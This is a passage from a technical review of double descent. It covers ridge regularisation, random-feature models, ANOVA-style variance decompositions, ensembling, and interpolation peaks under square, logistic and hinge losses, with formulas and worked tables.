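They find the peak to the left of γ = 1, whereas the exact noise term above has its maximum at γ = 1 + λ, because the two penalties are scaled differently. They sum the loss over samples and divide the features by √p, so their penalty, Λ, corresponds to λ = γΛ in the averaged loss. With Λ fixed, λ increases with γ and lowers the right side of the peak more than the left. The maximum of the noise term then lies at γ = 1/(1 + Λ), to the left of the threshold.

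Using fewer samples per update also lowers the peak when there is a penalty. Each update includes the whole penalty but only a fraction q of the data, so halving the samples per update has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In Li and Goldenfeld's solution, the final error therefore depends on the penalty Λ and on q only through Λ/q. They attribute the lower peak to random updates helping training escape sharp minima and find flatter ones, but this does not fit ridge regression, whose loss has only one minimum.

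Without a penalty, the starting parameters also affect the error above the threshold. Gradient descent never changes the parameters' components in directions that the training inputs do not span, so random starting values add their variance to the bias in those directions. Below the threshold, training eventually removes the effect of the starting values, so large random ones raise the error only above it. Any positive penalty removes the effect above the threshold too, but only after a time of order 1/Λ.

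### Tuning the penalty

A small penalty lowers the peak, but a well-chosen one can remove it. For isotropic features, the penalty that minimises the expected test error is

λ = γσ²/r².

The penalty that minimises test error is larger when the labels are noisier and when there are fewer samples per parameter. With r² = σ², the excess test error at this penalty is 0.41σ² at γ = 1/2, 0.62σ² at γ = 1 and 0.78σ² at γ = 2. For least squares, the excess test error at the same values of γ is σ², infinity and 1.5σ².

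Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, with an optimally tuned penalty, the test error averaged over training sets never rises when samples are added. The penalty may depend on n but not on the particular sample drawn. They assume independent Gaussian features of equal variance, a linear true rule and Gaussian label noise of constant variance. The result holds for every fixed β and all finite n and p.

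The proof uses the optimal penalty, which in the summed-loss convention is L = pσ²/r² and does not depend on n. At that penalty, each of the p directions contributes σ²/(s² + L) to the excess error, where s is the singular value of X for that direction, or 0 if the data do not reach it. This contribution falls as s grows. Adding a row to X never lowers any of its ordered singular values, so no contribution increases.

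The tuned penalty removes a jump that occurs in least squares. There, a new sample can raise a singular value s from exactly zero to a tiny positive number, and the contribution of that direction to the error then jumps from r²/p to σ²/s².

Nakkiran and colleagues show that any fixed L above the optimum also gives an error that never rises with n. The argument extends to any L of at least half the optimum, because the contribution of one direction, (r²L²/p + σ²s²)/(s² + L)², falls as s increases over its whole range exactly when L ≥ pσ²/(2r²). For weaker penalties, the contribution first rises and then falls, and the test error can still peak.

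A fixed penalty is therefore guaranteed to avoid the peak only if it is strong enough for the noise level, which is usually unknown. Suppose r² = 5σ². At γ = 1 the best penalty is λ = 0.2, which gives an excess error of 1.8σ², while λ = 0.01 gives 4.8σ², hardly better than the 5σ² of a model that ignores the data. A penalty that is too strong avoids the peak but increases the bias at every γ.

The best penalty can also change along the curve. Nakkiran and colleagues study growing models that receive a random p-dimensional projection of inputs with many independent coordinates. They prove that test error never rises with p if the penalty is tuned at each p. The part of the signal that the projection misses acts as label noise. A larger projection misses less of it, so the optimal penalty falls as p grows. In their experiment with features of variance 10 and 1, the tuned error fell steadily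 with n, but the best penalty varied with n. Likewise, no single value of weight decay, the equivalent penalty in deep learning, was best for convolutional networks of all widths.

Even with a tuned penalty, test error can rise as samples are added. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a distribution in which the input is (1, 0) with label 1 in 98 per cent of cases, and (0, 1) with label +20 or −20 at random in the other 2 per cent. The best predictor is linear, but only the second coordinate has noisy labels. With the best penalty for each sample size, the test error rises from just under 8.157 with one sample to just over 8.179 with two. Unavoidable noise accounts for 8 of each total, so the excess error rises by about 14 per cent. The same λ applies to both coordinates, although the noisy one needs a strong penalty and the clean one a weak penalty.

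The example combines non-Gaussian inputs with noise that depends on the input. For Gaussian inputs of any covariance and constant noise, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that ordinary tuned ridge regression is monotone in n. They checked a sufficient condition numerically but did not prove it. They did prove monotonicity for a modified penalty that accounts for the input covariance, which unlabelled data can help estimate.

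Tuning the penalty requires an estimate of the test error. The training error of a ridge fit is a poor estimate, because near the threshold it is far below the test error. According to Kamisoyama and colleagues, the training error tends to (λ/κ)² times the test error. With γ = 1, λ = 0.01 and r² = σ² = 1, the training error is about 0.05 and the test error about 5.6. Generalised cross-validation uses this relation to estimate the test error without a separate validation set. It estimates λ/κ from the eigenvalues of the training data, then divides the training error by the square of that ratio.

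### Peaks away from the threshold

Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, present a model whose peak lies at p < n and moves with the penalty. Each input is a signal along one fixed direction u plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/p in every coordinate. The label is a linear function of the signal alone, with no noise of its own. With a summed loss, a penalty of m on the squared parameters, and p fixed while n varies, the test error has a maximum at

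γ = 1/(1 + m).

This is γ = 0.99 for m = 0.01 and γ = 1/2 for m = 1. By contrast, they write, changing the amount of regularisation in ordinary ridge regression does not move the peak.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the noise term of ordinary ridge regression also peaks at 1/(1 + m) in the units of Li and Goldenfeld. In this model, input noise acts as label noise, because applying the true rule to a noisy input gives an error of variance (β·u)²/p, which is indistinguishable from an error in the label. For large p, the error formula of Li and Sonthalia reduces to σ² + V, with σ² = (β·u)²/p and λ = mγ, so the peak is the ordinary ridge peak, plotted along an axis on which λ grows with γ.

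The same reduction gives the noise term at the peak as (σ²/2)(√(1 + 1/m) − 1), which is 4.5σ² for m = 0.01 but only 0.21σ² for m = 1. A penalty strong enough to move the peak far from the threshold also nearly flattens it.

Li and Sonthalia attribute the displacement to the penalty's effect on the alignment between the labels and the singular vectors of the data. When they raised the singular values as the penalty would but left out the change in alignment, the peak returned to γ = 1, so larger singular values alone do not move it. However, ordinary ridge regression changes the alignment in the same way. Its factor s/(s² + nλ) is the product of 1/√(s² + nλ), which reflects the raised singular value, and s/√(s² + nλ), which reflects the alignment.

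Whether the peak falls to the left or right of the threshold thus depends on whether the experiment varies n or p, though the shift is small whenever the peak is tall. For features of variance 1 and a summed loss with penalty L, λ equals L/n. If n varies and p is fixed, the noise term peaks at γ = 1/(1 + L/p), on the underparameterised side. If p varies and n is fixed, it peaks at γ = 1 + L/n, on the overparameterised side.

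Li and Sonthalia also varied p at fixed n in their own model. The error peaked for m = 0.01 but fell steadily for m = 0.04 and m = 0.25. The norm of the fitted parameters can still peak at larger penalties, but input noise contributes the squared norm divided by p to the error, and the growth in p outweighs a modest peak in the norm.

In their other example, which has no penalty, a fraction π₁ of the samples are isotropic and the rest lie along a single direction z. The error diverges below γ = 1, at γ = π₁, where the number of isotropic samples equals the number of parameters. The remaining samples constrain only z, so they do not raise the small singular values in the other directions. A ridge penalty would round this peak too. As with the zero patterns of Huang and colleagues, the position of the peak depends on the number of samples that constrain the weakest directions, which can be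 smaller than the total sample size.

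## Random-feature models: which sources of randomness make the peak

In the linear regressions above, each parameter belongs to one input variable, so enlarging the model also changes the data it receives. A random-feature model removes this link. It is a neural network with two layers, where the first layer keeps its random starting weights and ridge regression fits only the second:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√d), with i running from 1 to p.

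The input x has d coordinates, the wᵢ are random vectors, and φ is a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU or tanh. Only the p coefficients aᵢ are fitted, so p can grow while n and d stay the same. For any given first layer, the model is still a linear regression on the n × p matrix of feature values, and small singular values of that matrix amplify errors as before. The matrix now has two sources of randomness, the training inputs and the first layer.

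The model is also a rough approximation of trained networks. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, explain that the weights of some networks barely change during training, so these networks stay close to linear functions of their parameters. For a two-layer network, that linear function has one group of features for each layer's weights, and the random-feature model keeps only the second layer's group.

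### A peak without label noise

Mei and Montanari (2020) derive the exact error curve in *The generalization error of random features regression*. They let n, p and d grow at fixed ratios, draw the inputs and the wᵢ uniformly from a sphere, and minimise the average squared loss plus (pλ/d)‖a‖². They define the bias as the error that remains after averaging over the label noise, and the variance as the rest. As λ goes to zero, both diverge at p = n, so the test error peaks even when the labels have no noise. The theorem holds for fixed positive λ, and they conjecture that the minimum-norm interpolator has the same limit.

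Isotropic least squares has no such peak because it can express the true rule exactly, whereas p random features generally cannot. The size of the misfit depends on the activation function φ. In the proportional limit, each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise. The linear part's share of the variance, ρ, is the fraction of the variance of φ(z) that a linear function of z explains when z is standard normal. It is about 0.73 for ReLU and 0.92 for tanh.

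Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derive formulas for Gaussian inputs and a linear true rule. Without a penalty, and with a signal strength of 1, their formulas simplify to an excess test error of

- (A + σ²)/(1 − γ) − σ² for γ < 1,
- (A + σ²)/(γ − 1) + A²(1 + Q) + σ²Q for γ > 1.

Here A = 1 − C, where C is the smaller root of C² − (1/ρ + k/d)C + k/d = 0 and k is the smaller of n and p. Below the threshold, A is the share of the signal that no linear combination of the features can express. The number Q equals AC/(1/ρ − 1 + A²), and σ²Q is the noise term of an infinitely wide model.

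Near the threshold, the error on both sides is about (A + σ²)/|1 − γ|, so the part of the signal that the model cannot express has the same effect as label noise of variance A. The table gives values for ReLU with three samples per input dimension, the setting in which Mei and Montanari plot a peak without label noise.

| γ | Excess error, σ² = 0 | Excess error, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
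| 0.9 | 1.63 | 2.53 |
| 1.11 | 1.33 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.087 |
| ∞ | 0.028 | 0.060 |

At the threshold, A is 0.145, so label noise of variance 0.145 would double the height of the noiseless curve near the peak. The second descent is also much deeper than in isotropic least squares. Without label noise, the lowest error below the threshold is about 0.62, more than twenty times the error at infinite width.

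Any nonlinear part of the true rule also adds to the effective noise, because a model with n and p proportional to d can learn only the linear part. Mei and Montanari compared two noiseless rules, each with a nonlinear part of variance 0.5, to a linear rule with label noise of the same variance, and the three error curves nearly coincided.

A peak can also occur without label noise when the network has no nonlinear activation. In *What Causes the Test Error?*, Lin and Dobriban (2020) study a network with no activation function, whose first layer projects the d inputs onto p ≤ d random perpendicular directions. The model cannot capture a share 1 − p/d of the signal, and this share acts as label noise, as in the random projections that Nakkiran and colleagues studied. Without a penalty, it replaces A in the formula for γ < 1.

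### Four ways to divide the same error

The prediction at a test point depends on the first layer W, the training inputs X and the label errors ε. Several papers reach different conclusions about which of the three causes the peak.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, remove one source at a time. They count the variance due to ε with W and X held fixed as noise variance. They then average over ε and count the remaining variance due to W, with X held fixed, as initialisation variance. Whatever variance is left is sampling variance, and the bias is the error of the prediction averaged over all three sources. In their calculation, which uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics but agrees closely with simulations, only the noise and initialisation variances diverge at p = n. The bias and the sampling variance have a kink there and are constant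 above it. They conclude that noise and initialisation cause the peak, and that the bias of Mei and Montanari diverges because it includes the initialisation variance.

Adlam and Pennington object that the result depends on the order of removal. They use the analysis of variance (ANOVA), a statistical method that treats all sources alike and gives their interactions separate terms. With f̂ for the prediction, the term for the first layer alone is

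V_W = Var(E[f̂ | W]),

the variance that remains after averaging over everything except W. The interaction of the first layer with the inputs is

V_WX = Var(E[f̂ | W, X]) − V_W − V_X,

the variance that W and X explain together beyond what each explains alone. The other terms follow the same pattern, and all of them are averages over test points. The terms for ε alone and for ε with W are zero in this model. Label errors shift the prediction in a systematic direction only in combination with particular inputs.

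The next table applies these definitions to the ReLU example with n = 3d and σ² = 0.1.

| Term | γ = 1.11 | γ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| First layer alone, V_W | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Inputs alone, V_X | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Inputs and label noise, V_Xε | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| First layer and inputs, V_WX | 1.20 | 14.4 |
| First layer, inputs and label noise, V_WXε | 0.90 | 10.0 |

Only the two terms that involve both the first layer and the inputs, V_WX and V_WXε, diverge. V_WX diverges even without label noise, and V_WXε adds to the peak in proportion to σ². Lin and Dobriban independently prove the same for their linear network, where these two terms go to infinity at p = n as λ goes to zero and the others stay finite.

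They also show why the earlier conclusions differ. When one source is removed before another, its share includes every interaction between them. The six terms above can therefore yield quite different accounts of the same total, 2.26 at γ = 1.11:

| Order of removal | Bias | Label noise | Inputs | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise only | 1.33 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Label noise, first layer, inputs | 0.021 | 0.93 | 0.007 | 1.30 |
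| Label noise, inputs, first layer | 0.021 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Inputs, label noise, first layer | 0.021 | 0 | 2.13 | 0.11 |

The top row uses Mei and Montanari's decomposition, and the row below it uses that of d'Ascoli and colleagues. Swapping the order of the inputs and the first layer moves V_WX from one column to the other, so the choice of training inputs, rather than the initialisation, seems to cause most of the peak. Removing the inputs first makes even the label noise appear harmless, although noise-free labels would reduce the total by 0.93.

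These rows are all correct, but they suit different questions. If the features and the data are already fixed, only the label noise is random, so the top row is the natural choice. The symmetric version is more useful for explaining the peak, because it can be used to predict what happens when any one source of randomness is averaged out.

Lin and Dobriban write that they do not fully understand why the interactions are so large. The reason may be that, close to the threshold, the error lies mostly along the few directions of the feature matrix with the smallest singular values, which depend jointly on the inputs and the first layer. Changing either one changes these directions, so the resulting models have large but nearly unrelated errors, which cancel when the models are averaged over either source.

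### What averaging several models removes

Ensembling averages the predictions of K models that have independent first layers and learn from the same training set. It divides V_W, V_WX and V_WXε by K and leaves the bias, V_X and V_Xε unchanged. In the ReLU example at γ = 1.11, averaging ten models reduces the excess error from 2.26 to 0.28. Averaging infinitely many reduces it to 0.060, the error of a single infinitely wide model. D'Ascoli and colleagues find that above the threshold the error of an infinite ensemble is the same at every γ, so a larger model's only advantage there is that it averages over more random features.

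With finite K and no penalty, the test error still diverges at the peak, with 1/K of the original strength, whereas a ridge penalty rounds the peak. The best penalty becomes smaller as K grows. With n = d and little label noise, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that an infinite ensemble with almost no penalty always did better than one model with the best penalty.

Whether it is better to double the features or to train a second model and average the two depends on which side of the threshold the original model is on. At γ = 1/2, doubling the features puts the model exactly on the peak, while averaging two models lowers the error. At γ = 1.11 in the ReLU example, doubling the features reduces the error to 0.26, while averaging two models reduces it only to 1.16.

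Averaging over training sets also removes the divergence, because both diverging terms involve the inputs. Adlam and Pennington call this bagging, but they give each model an independent training set, whereas ordinary bagging resamples a single one. In the ReLU example, averaging over ten independent training sets gives an error of 0.34, while a single model of the same size trained on all the samples has an error of 0.16. The result is therefore more useful for explaining the peak than for deciding how to use data.

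If computing time is the only limit, they show that the best ratio of training sets to first layers is (V_X + V_Xε)/V_W. In the example at γ = 1.11 this ratio is about 0.36, which means using more first layers than training sets. In very wide models V_W vanishes, and new training sets are the better choice.

A well-chosen ridge penalty reduces the same terms as averaging does. When Lin and Dobriban replaced a fixed λ of 0.01 with the best value, V_WX and V_WXε shrank sharply, while V_W, V_X and V_Xε stayed on almost the same scale.

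### The linear and nonlinear peaks

The decompositions so far describe the peak at n = p. When n varies, a second peak can appear near n = d, where the number of samples equals the input dimension. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, call the peak at n = d linear and the peak at n = p nonlinear. They found both in random-feature models and in small trained networks with noisy labels.

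Each feature has a linear part and a nonlinear part. The linear parts of all p features are combinations of only d inputs, so together they form a matrix of rank at most d. At n = d this matrix has very small singular values, just as in ordinary regression on the inputs. But the nonlinear parts, which behave like independent noise, add variance in the directions where the linear parts have little. The smallest singular values of the whole feature matrix therefore reach zero only at n = p, where the nonlinear parts can no longer prevent this.

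The nonlinear part therefore works like a built-in ridge penalty. When p is much larger than n and d, the unpenalised model is equivalent to ridge regression on the d inputs with

λ = (d/n)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

Inserting this penalty into the noise term of ridge regression shows that the linear peak in that term is finite and rounded. It lies at n = d/ρ and has height

(σ²/2)(1/√(1 − ρ) − 1).

For ReLU this is 0.47σ² at n = 1.36d, and for tanh it is 1.27σ² at n = 1.09d. As the activation approaches a linear function, ρ goes to 1 and the linear peak becomes the divergence of ordinary least squares.

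The built-in penalty can also be stronger than necessary. Mei and Montanari prove that very wide models have the lowest test error with no added penalty once the ratio of signal to noise exceeds a critical value. Their expression for this value simplifies to ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 2.8 for ReLU. In isotropic linear regression, by contrast, some positive penalty is always best when the labels are noisy.

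The linear peak comes entirely from V_Xε, so it disappears when the labels are noise-free, while the part of the nonlinear peak proportional to A remains. Even with noisy labels, the falling bias can hide the linear peak. A penalty at least half as large as the optimal penalty rules out a linear peak, and the built-in penalty of a very wide model is that large when the signal-to-noise ratio is at least ρ/(2(1 − ρ)). This threshold is 1.4 for ReLU and 5.75 for tanh. In a tanh model, d'Ascoli and colleagues saw only the nonlinear peak at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, and both peaks at 0.2.

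They also compared activation functions at a ratio of 0.2. A more nonlinear function strengthened the peak at n = p and weakened the one at n = d. Their value of ρ for ReLU is 0.5 rather than 0.73 because they count the function's average output as part of the nonlinearity. That average doesn't affect the error in Mei and Montanari's formulas, so 0.73 is the better measure of how strongly ReLU suppresses the linear peak.

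Ensembling and a moderate ridge penalty lowered the nonlinear peak in their calculations but hardly changed the linear one. Ensembling has little effect on the linear peak because averaging over first layers does not reduce the ANOVA term V_Xε. The ridge penalty has little effect because it is small compared with the built-in penalty it adds to. An added penalty as large as the built-in one would lower the linear peak, so their statement that regularisation cannot suppress it is too strong.

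### When two peaks look like one

If p is only a few times d, the two peaks are close together. We can infer their shape in this case from the formulas above. The table shows the excess error for tanh as n varies, with p fixed, σ² = 5 and no penalty.

| n/p | d = p/3 | d = p/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| 1/3 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 1/2 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| 2/3 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3/2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
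| 2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

With d = p/10, the error has two clear peaks, one near n/p = 0.1 and one at n = p. With d = p/3, the error rises until n = p, and the linear peak is only a shoulder on the overparameterised side. On a logarithmic axis of n/p, this curve looks like a single lopsided peak, with an error of 10.4 at n = p/2 and 5.1 at n = 2p. With a small ridge penalty, it would look similar, but the peak would be finite.

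Repeating the learning curve with a different input dimension d, while keeping p, the signal strength and the label noise fixed, tests whether the asymmetry comes from a merged linear peak. If it does, the shoulder moves in proportion to d while the maximum stays at n = p. In the table, reducing d from p/3 to p/10 changes the left side completely and the right side hardly at all. An asymmetry that does not move with d needs another explanation. In models whose number of parameters depends on d, the nonlinear peak would also move, so this test requires a way to hold p fixed.

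The different causes of the peaks suggest two further checks. Reducing label noise should shrink the shoulder faster than the main peak, because part of the main peak does not depend on label noise. Averaging over many first layers should lower the main peak but leave the shoulder in place.

A feature curve fixes n and d and varies p, so it never crosses n = d and cannot contain a merged pair of this kind. But if n is close to d, the linear peak raises the error across the whole overparameterised side. For tanh and n = 1.09d, the noise term levels off at 1.27σ² as p grows instead of falling to zero, so the error to the right of the peak descends to a high plateau.

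## Classification losses: peaks where the data stop being separable

The peaks described so far come from fitting numerical labels with the squared loss. A classifier has an easier task. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, it computes a score x·β and predicts the score's sign, so it is right whenever the product t = y(x·β) is positive. Three common training losses depend only on this product:

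- square loss, (1 − t)²,
- logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−t)),
- hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t).

The square loss is zero only if t = 1 for every training sample, which means solving n linear equations and generally requires p ≥ n. The hinge loss is zero wherever t ≥ 1, and the logistic loss approaches zero as t grows. If some β puts every training sample on the correct side of the boundary, scaling it up makes every t large, which brings the hinge loss to zero and the logistic loss as close to zero as desired. Data for which such a β exists are linearly separable. Since n inequalities are easier to satisfy than n equations, these losses have an interpolation threshold below p = n.

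### Where the data become separable

If the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, the threshold is γ = 1/2. This follows from Thomas Cover's counting theorem. The chance that some boundary through the origin separates n points in p dimensions equals the chance that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than p heads. For large n, that chance jumps from near 0 to near 1 as p passes n/2.

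Labels that depend on the inputs are easier to separate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, prove where the threshold lies for Gaussian inputs when the probability of each label follows a logistic curve. For two equally common classes it is

γ* = min over b of E[max(0, Z − bV)²].

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and V is the label times the input's standardised component along the true direction. The number b is the weight that a candidate boundary puts on the true direction, relative to its combined weight on all other directions. With no signal, V is symmetric about zero, the best b is 0, and the formula gives Cover's 1/2. A stronger signal makes V mostly positive, and γ* falls towards zero. Unequal classes also lower γ*, to 0.255 for a 90:10 split with uninformative inputs. Correlations between the inputs have no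 effect, because an invertible linear change of coordinates keeps separable data separable. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of binary labels and to elliptical input distributions.

The same geometric argument applies to another standard model, in which each class is a Gaussian cluster with variance 1 in every direction. If the clusters are equally large and their centres lie at distance r on either side of the origin, the threshold is

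γ* = min over c of E[max(0, Z − c)²] / (1 − c²/r²), with 0 ≤ c < r.

This is 0.27 for r = 1 and 0.048 for r = 2, so when r = 2 a model with one parameter for every 20 samples can separate the training data. The error rate at the threshold is Φ(−c), where c is the minimising value and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For r = 2 this is 4.8%, compared with 2.3% for the best possible classifier.

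### What happens to the weights

On the underparameterised side of γ*, the logistic loss has a finite minimiser. Its length grows without limit as γ approaches γ*, because a long β adds little to the training loss when almost no training samples are misclassified. Beyond γ* there is no finite minimiser, since lengthening a separating β always lowers the training loss.

*Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) describes how, under gradient descent in this range, the length of β keeps growing while its direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier is the boundary whose distance to the nearest training sample, called the margin, is as large as possible. The hinge loss with a vanishing penalty selects the same direction, but its β has a finite length of one over the margin.

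The margin is zero at γ* and grows beyond it, so the hinge solution is longest just past the threshold. Logistic regression behaves similarly in practice, because reducing its training loss tenfold requires raising the smallest t by about ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which adds 2.3 divided by the margin to the length of β. Training that stops at a given small loss therefore leaves β much longer near the threshold than far above it.

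In least squares, only the noise in β diverges at γ = 1, so the signal becomes negligible by comparison and the direction of β is random. At the separability threshold, the signal and noise parts of β grow in proportion, so its direction remains informative.

### Test loss and error rate

The error rate depends only on the direction of β, because doubling β leaves the sign of every score unchanged. The test loss also depends on the length of β, because the logistic and hinge losses on a misclassified sample grow roughly in proportion to that length.

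Test loss and error rate can behave very differently, as the clusters with r = 2 show. For the maximum-margin classifier that the hinge loss selects, the test loss falls from infinity at γ = 0.048 to 0.20 at γ = 0.071 and 0.13 at γ = 0.14. Over the same range, the error rate rises slightly, from 4.8% to 5.3%. The test loss thus has a steep second descent, while the error rate has only a kink at the threshold, because it climbs from 2.3% to 4.8% below the threshold and then almost levels off. Logistic regression behaves similarly. When β points in the direction it has at the threshold, the test loss exceeds ln 2, the loss of a model with all weights zero, once the length of β exceeds about 34, even though the classifier is still right on 95% of new samples.

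For least squares, the two measures differ in another way. Kini and Thrampoulidis derive the size of the signal part of β, a, and of the noise part, b. For the two clusters and γ < 1,

a = r/(1 + r²) and b² = γ/((1 − γ)(1 + r²)).

The error rate is Φ(−ra/√(a² + b²)), and the test loss is (1 − ra)² + a² + b². As b goes to infinity, the test loss diverges, but the error rate only rises to 1/2. The table compares these values with the error rate of the maximum-margin classifier, again for r = 2.

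| γ | Test loss, least squares | Error rate, least squares | Error rate, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 0.21 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 28% | 6.8% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 43% | 7.0% |
| 1 | ∞ | 50% | 7.0% |
| 1.11 | 2.0 | 29% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 12% | 8.2% |

Near γ = 1, the error rate of least squares is below 1/2 by an amount proportional to √|1 − γ|, with the same constant on both sides. The error rate therefore peaks in a cusp, its slope becoming infinite as γ approaches 1, whereas the test loss diverges. The behaviour of the maximum-margin classifier does not change at γ = 1.

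### Square loss against logistic loss

In this example, every model receives the full signal, so extra features only add noise, and the error rate of the maximum-margin classifier never falls as γ grows. Kini and Thrampoulidis instead let the visible part of the signal grow with the number of features, and the error rate can then fall again beyond the threshold. They train to convergence without a penalty, on data from either the logistic model or the two-cluster model.

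In their curves, the square-loss error peaks at γ = 1 regardless of the data. The logistic error peaks at the separability threshold, which is always below 1/2 and changes with the signal. They find that the two losses perform almost identically below the separability threshold, and that the logistic loss is always better for p > n. The loss with the lowest error over all model sizes depends on the data. On logistic data, least squares has the lower minimum if the first few features carry most of the signal, and logistic regression does if the signal is more spread out. The logistic error also changes much less with model size, even around its peak.

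Their square-loss curves also show that test error peaks where the loss used in training reaches zero. The threshold is commonly located where the training error rate reaches zero, but that can happen earlier. A least-squares classifier can classify every training sample correctly before γ reaches 1, yet its test error keeps rising until γ = 1.

*Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) compares square and logistic loss in a random-feature model. Each label is the sign of a linear function of d hidden Gaussian variables, without noise. Each of the p features is the sign of a random projection of those variables. With three samples per hidden variable and a penalty of 10⁻⁴, the test error again peaks at p = n for square loss and at the separability threshold for logistic loss. The paper's formulas come from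 a non-rigorous method of statistical physics but agree closely with simulations.

The logistic loss gives the lower error at every p except in a narrow range around the logistic peak, both at the small penalty and at the best penalty for each p. The same exception appears in the table above, where least squares has the lower error from γ = 0.048 to about γ = 1/3. The choice of loss matters less away from the peaks. With infinitely many features and the best penalty, the error rate is about 17% for the square loss and 16% for the logistic loss.

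Gerace and colleagues also calculate how the logistic peak moves. When d is much larger than n, the features carry almost no information about the labels, and the threshold is Cover's p/n = 1/2. As n/d grows, the features become more correlated with one another and with the labels, and fewer are needed to separate the data. Replacing the Gaussian projections with orthogonal ones lowers the threshold further. The position of the peak on a feature curve for logistic regression therefore depends partly on how hard the labels are to predict.

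### How a penalty flattens the peak

In *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (2020), Mignacco and colleagues analyse square, hinge and logistic losses with a ridge penalty on data from two Gaussian clusters. They find an interpolation peak when regularisation is weak, and show that in some cases a suitable penalty gives the lowest error any method can achieve. For clusters of equal size, that penalty is infinitely strong. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) extends this kind of exact theory to any fixed number of clusters with arbitrary covariances.

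For the square loss and equal clusters, the effect of the penalty follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law. The next table gives error rates for r = 2, with the loss averaged over samples as in ridge regression.

| λ | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 50% | 12.4% |
| 0.01 | 8.7% | 22.3% | 12.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| ∞ | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.1% |

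A penalty of λ = 0.1 almost removes the peak, and at λ = 1 the error rate rises steadily with γ. At γ = 1 the gap between the error rate and 1/2 grows as λ^(1/4), so even λ = 0.0001 lowers the error rate from 50% to 40%. The peak measured in an experiment may therefore be modest in the error rate but very tall in the test loss.

In the last row, an infinitely strong penalty shrinks β to zero, but the direction of β converges to that of the average of yx over the training samples, which is the best available estimate of the direction between the centres. This model has the lowest error rate in every column, even though its square loss is no better than that of a model that ignores the data.

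### Graph convolution

*Asymptotic generalization error of a single-layer graph convolutional network* studies a classifier that scores each node using the sum of its neighbours' features and a weighted copy of its own. With the square loss and a weak penalty, the test loss peaks when the number of labelled nodes equals the number of features. With the logistic loss, the peak lies where the training data stop being separable, and its position depends on the weight given to the node's own features.

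The paper's description of the square-loss peak is not entirely consistent. The appendix reports, for both losses, the inflexion in accuracy mentioned earlier, but the main text gives the accuracy of the unregularised square loss as exactly 1/2 at the peak. That would be a dip rather than an inflexion, because the accuracy is above 1/2 on both sides. The two descriptions are compatible if the appendix refers to a small positive penalty and the main text to none, as the quick response to weak penalties in the table above suggests.

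When the graph is very informative, the logistic peak disappears for the best weighting of a node's own features, probably because the training nodes are then separable however many of them are labelled. Logistic regression then needs no penalty, while the square loss needs a strong one. With the best penalty for each, the square, logistic and hinge losses give nearly the same accuracy. A strong penalty keeps all scores close to zero, where all three losses are nearly linear in t, so minimising any of them gives the same weight direction.

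### A logistic student with a regression peak

The threshold also depends on the training targets. In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher instead of the original labels. In *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation*, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2020) study a teacher and a student that are both linear classifiers. Both are trained with the logistic loss on two Gaussian clusters, one four times as large as the other, and the student can use only half of the input features.

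If the teacher is trained on separable data with almost no penalty, its weights become very large and its output probabilities are practically 0 or 1. Training the student on these outputs is then ordinary logistic regression, and the student's test error peaks at its own separability threshold. If the teacher has a ridge penalty, its outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the student's loss on a sample is lowest when its score equals the teacher's score, which is finite. Matching n scores means solving n linear equations, so the peak moves to the point where the number of samples equals the number of trainable weights, as in least squares.

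This second peak depends on the missing features, whose contribution to the teacher's scores acts like label noise for the student. A student with access to all the features could match the teacher exactly once n reached p, just as noiseless least squares recovers a linear rule. The logistic loss therefore puts the peak at the separability threshold only when the targets are certain, because the conditions for a perfect fit are inequalities only in that case.

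### Losses without a finite interpolating solution

In logistic regression, a peak can occur even though no finite weights bring the training loss to zero. Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, test whether the same is true of neural networks that predict the time until an event such as death. They prove that four common models can come arbitrarily close to their lowest possible training loss, but only with weights that grow without limit. In PC-Hazard, for instance, the lowest loss requires a predicted risk of exactly zero in every period when a subject had no event, but the network's output function approaches zero only as its input goes to minus infinity.

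They trained all four models on simulated data without regularisation and increased the width of the networks:

| Model | Test loss beyond the threshold |
|---|---|
| PC-Hazard | falls clearly, but stays above its first minimum |
| DeepSurv | drifts down slightly to a high plateau |
| Nnet-Survival | rises sharply |
| N-MTLR | rises |

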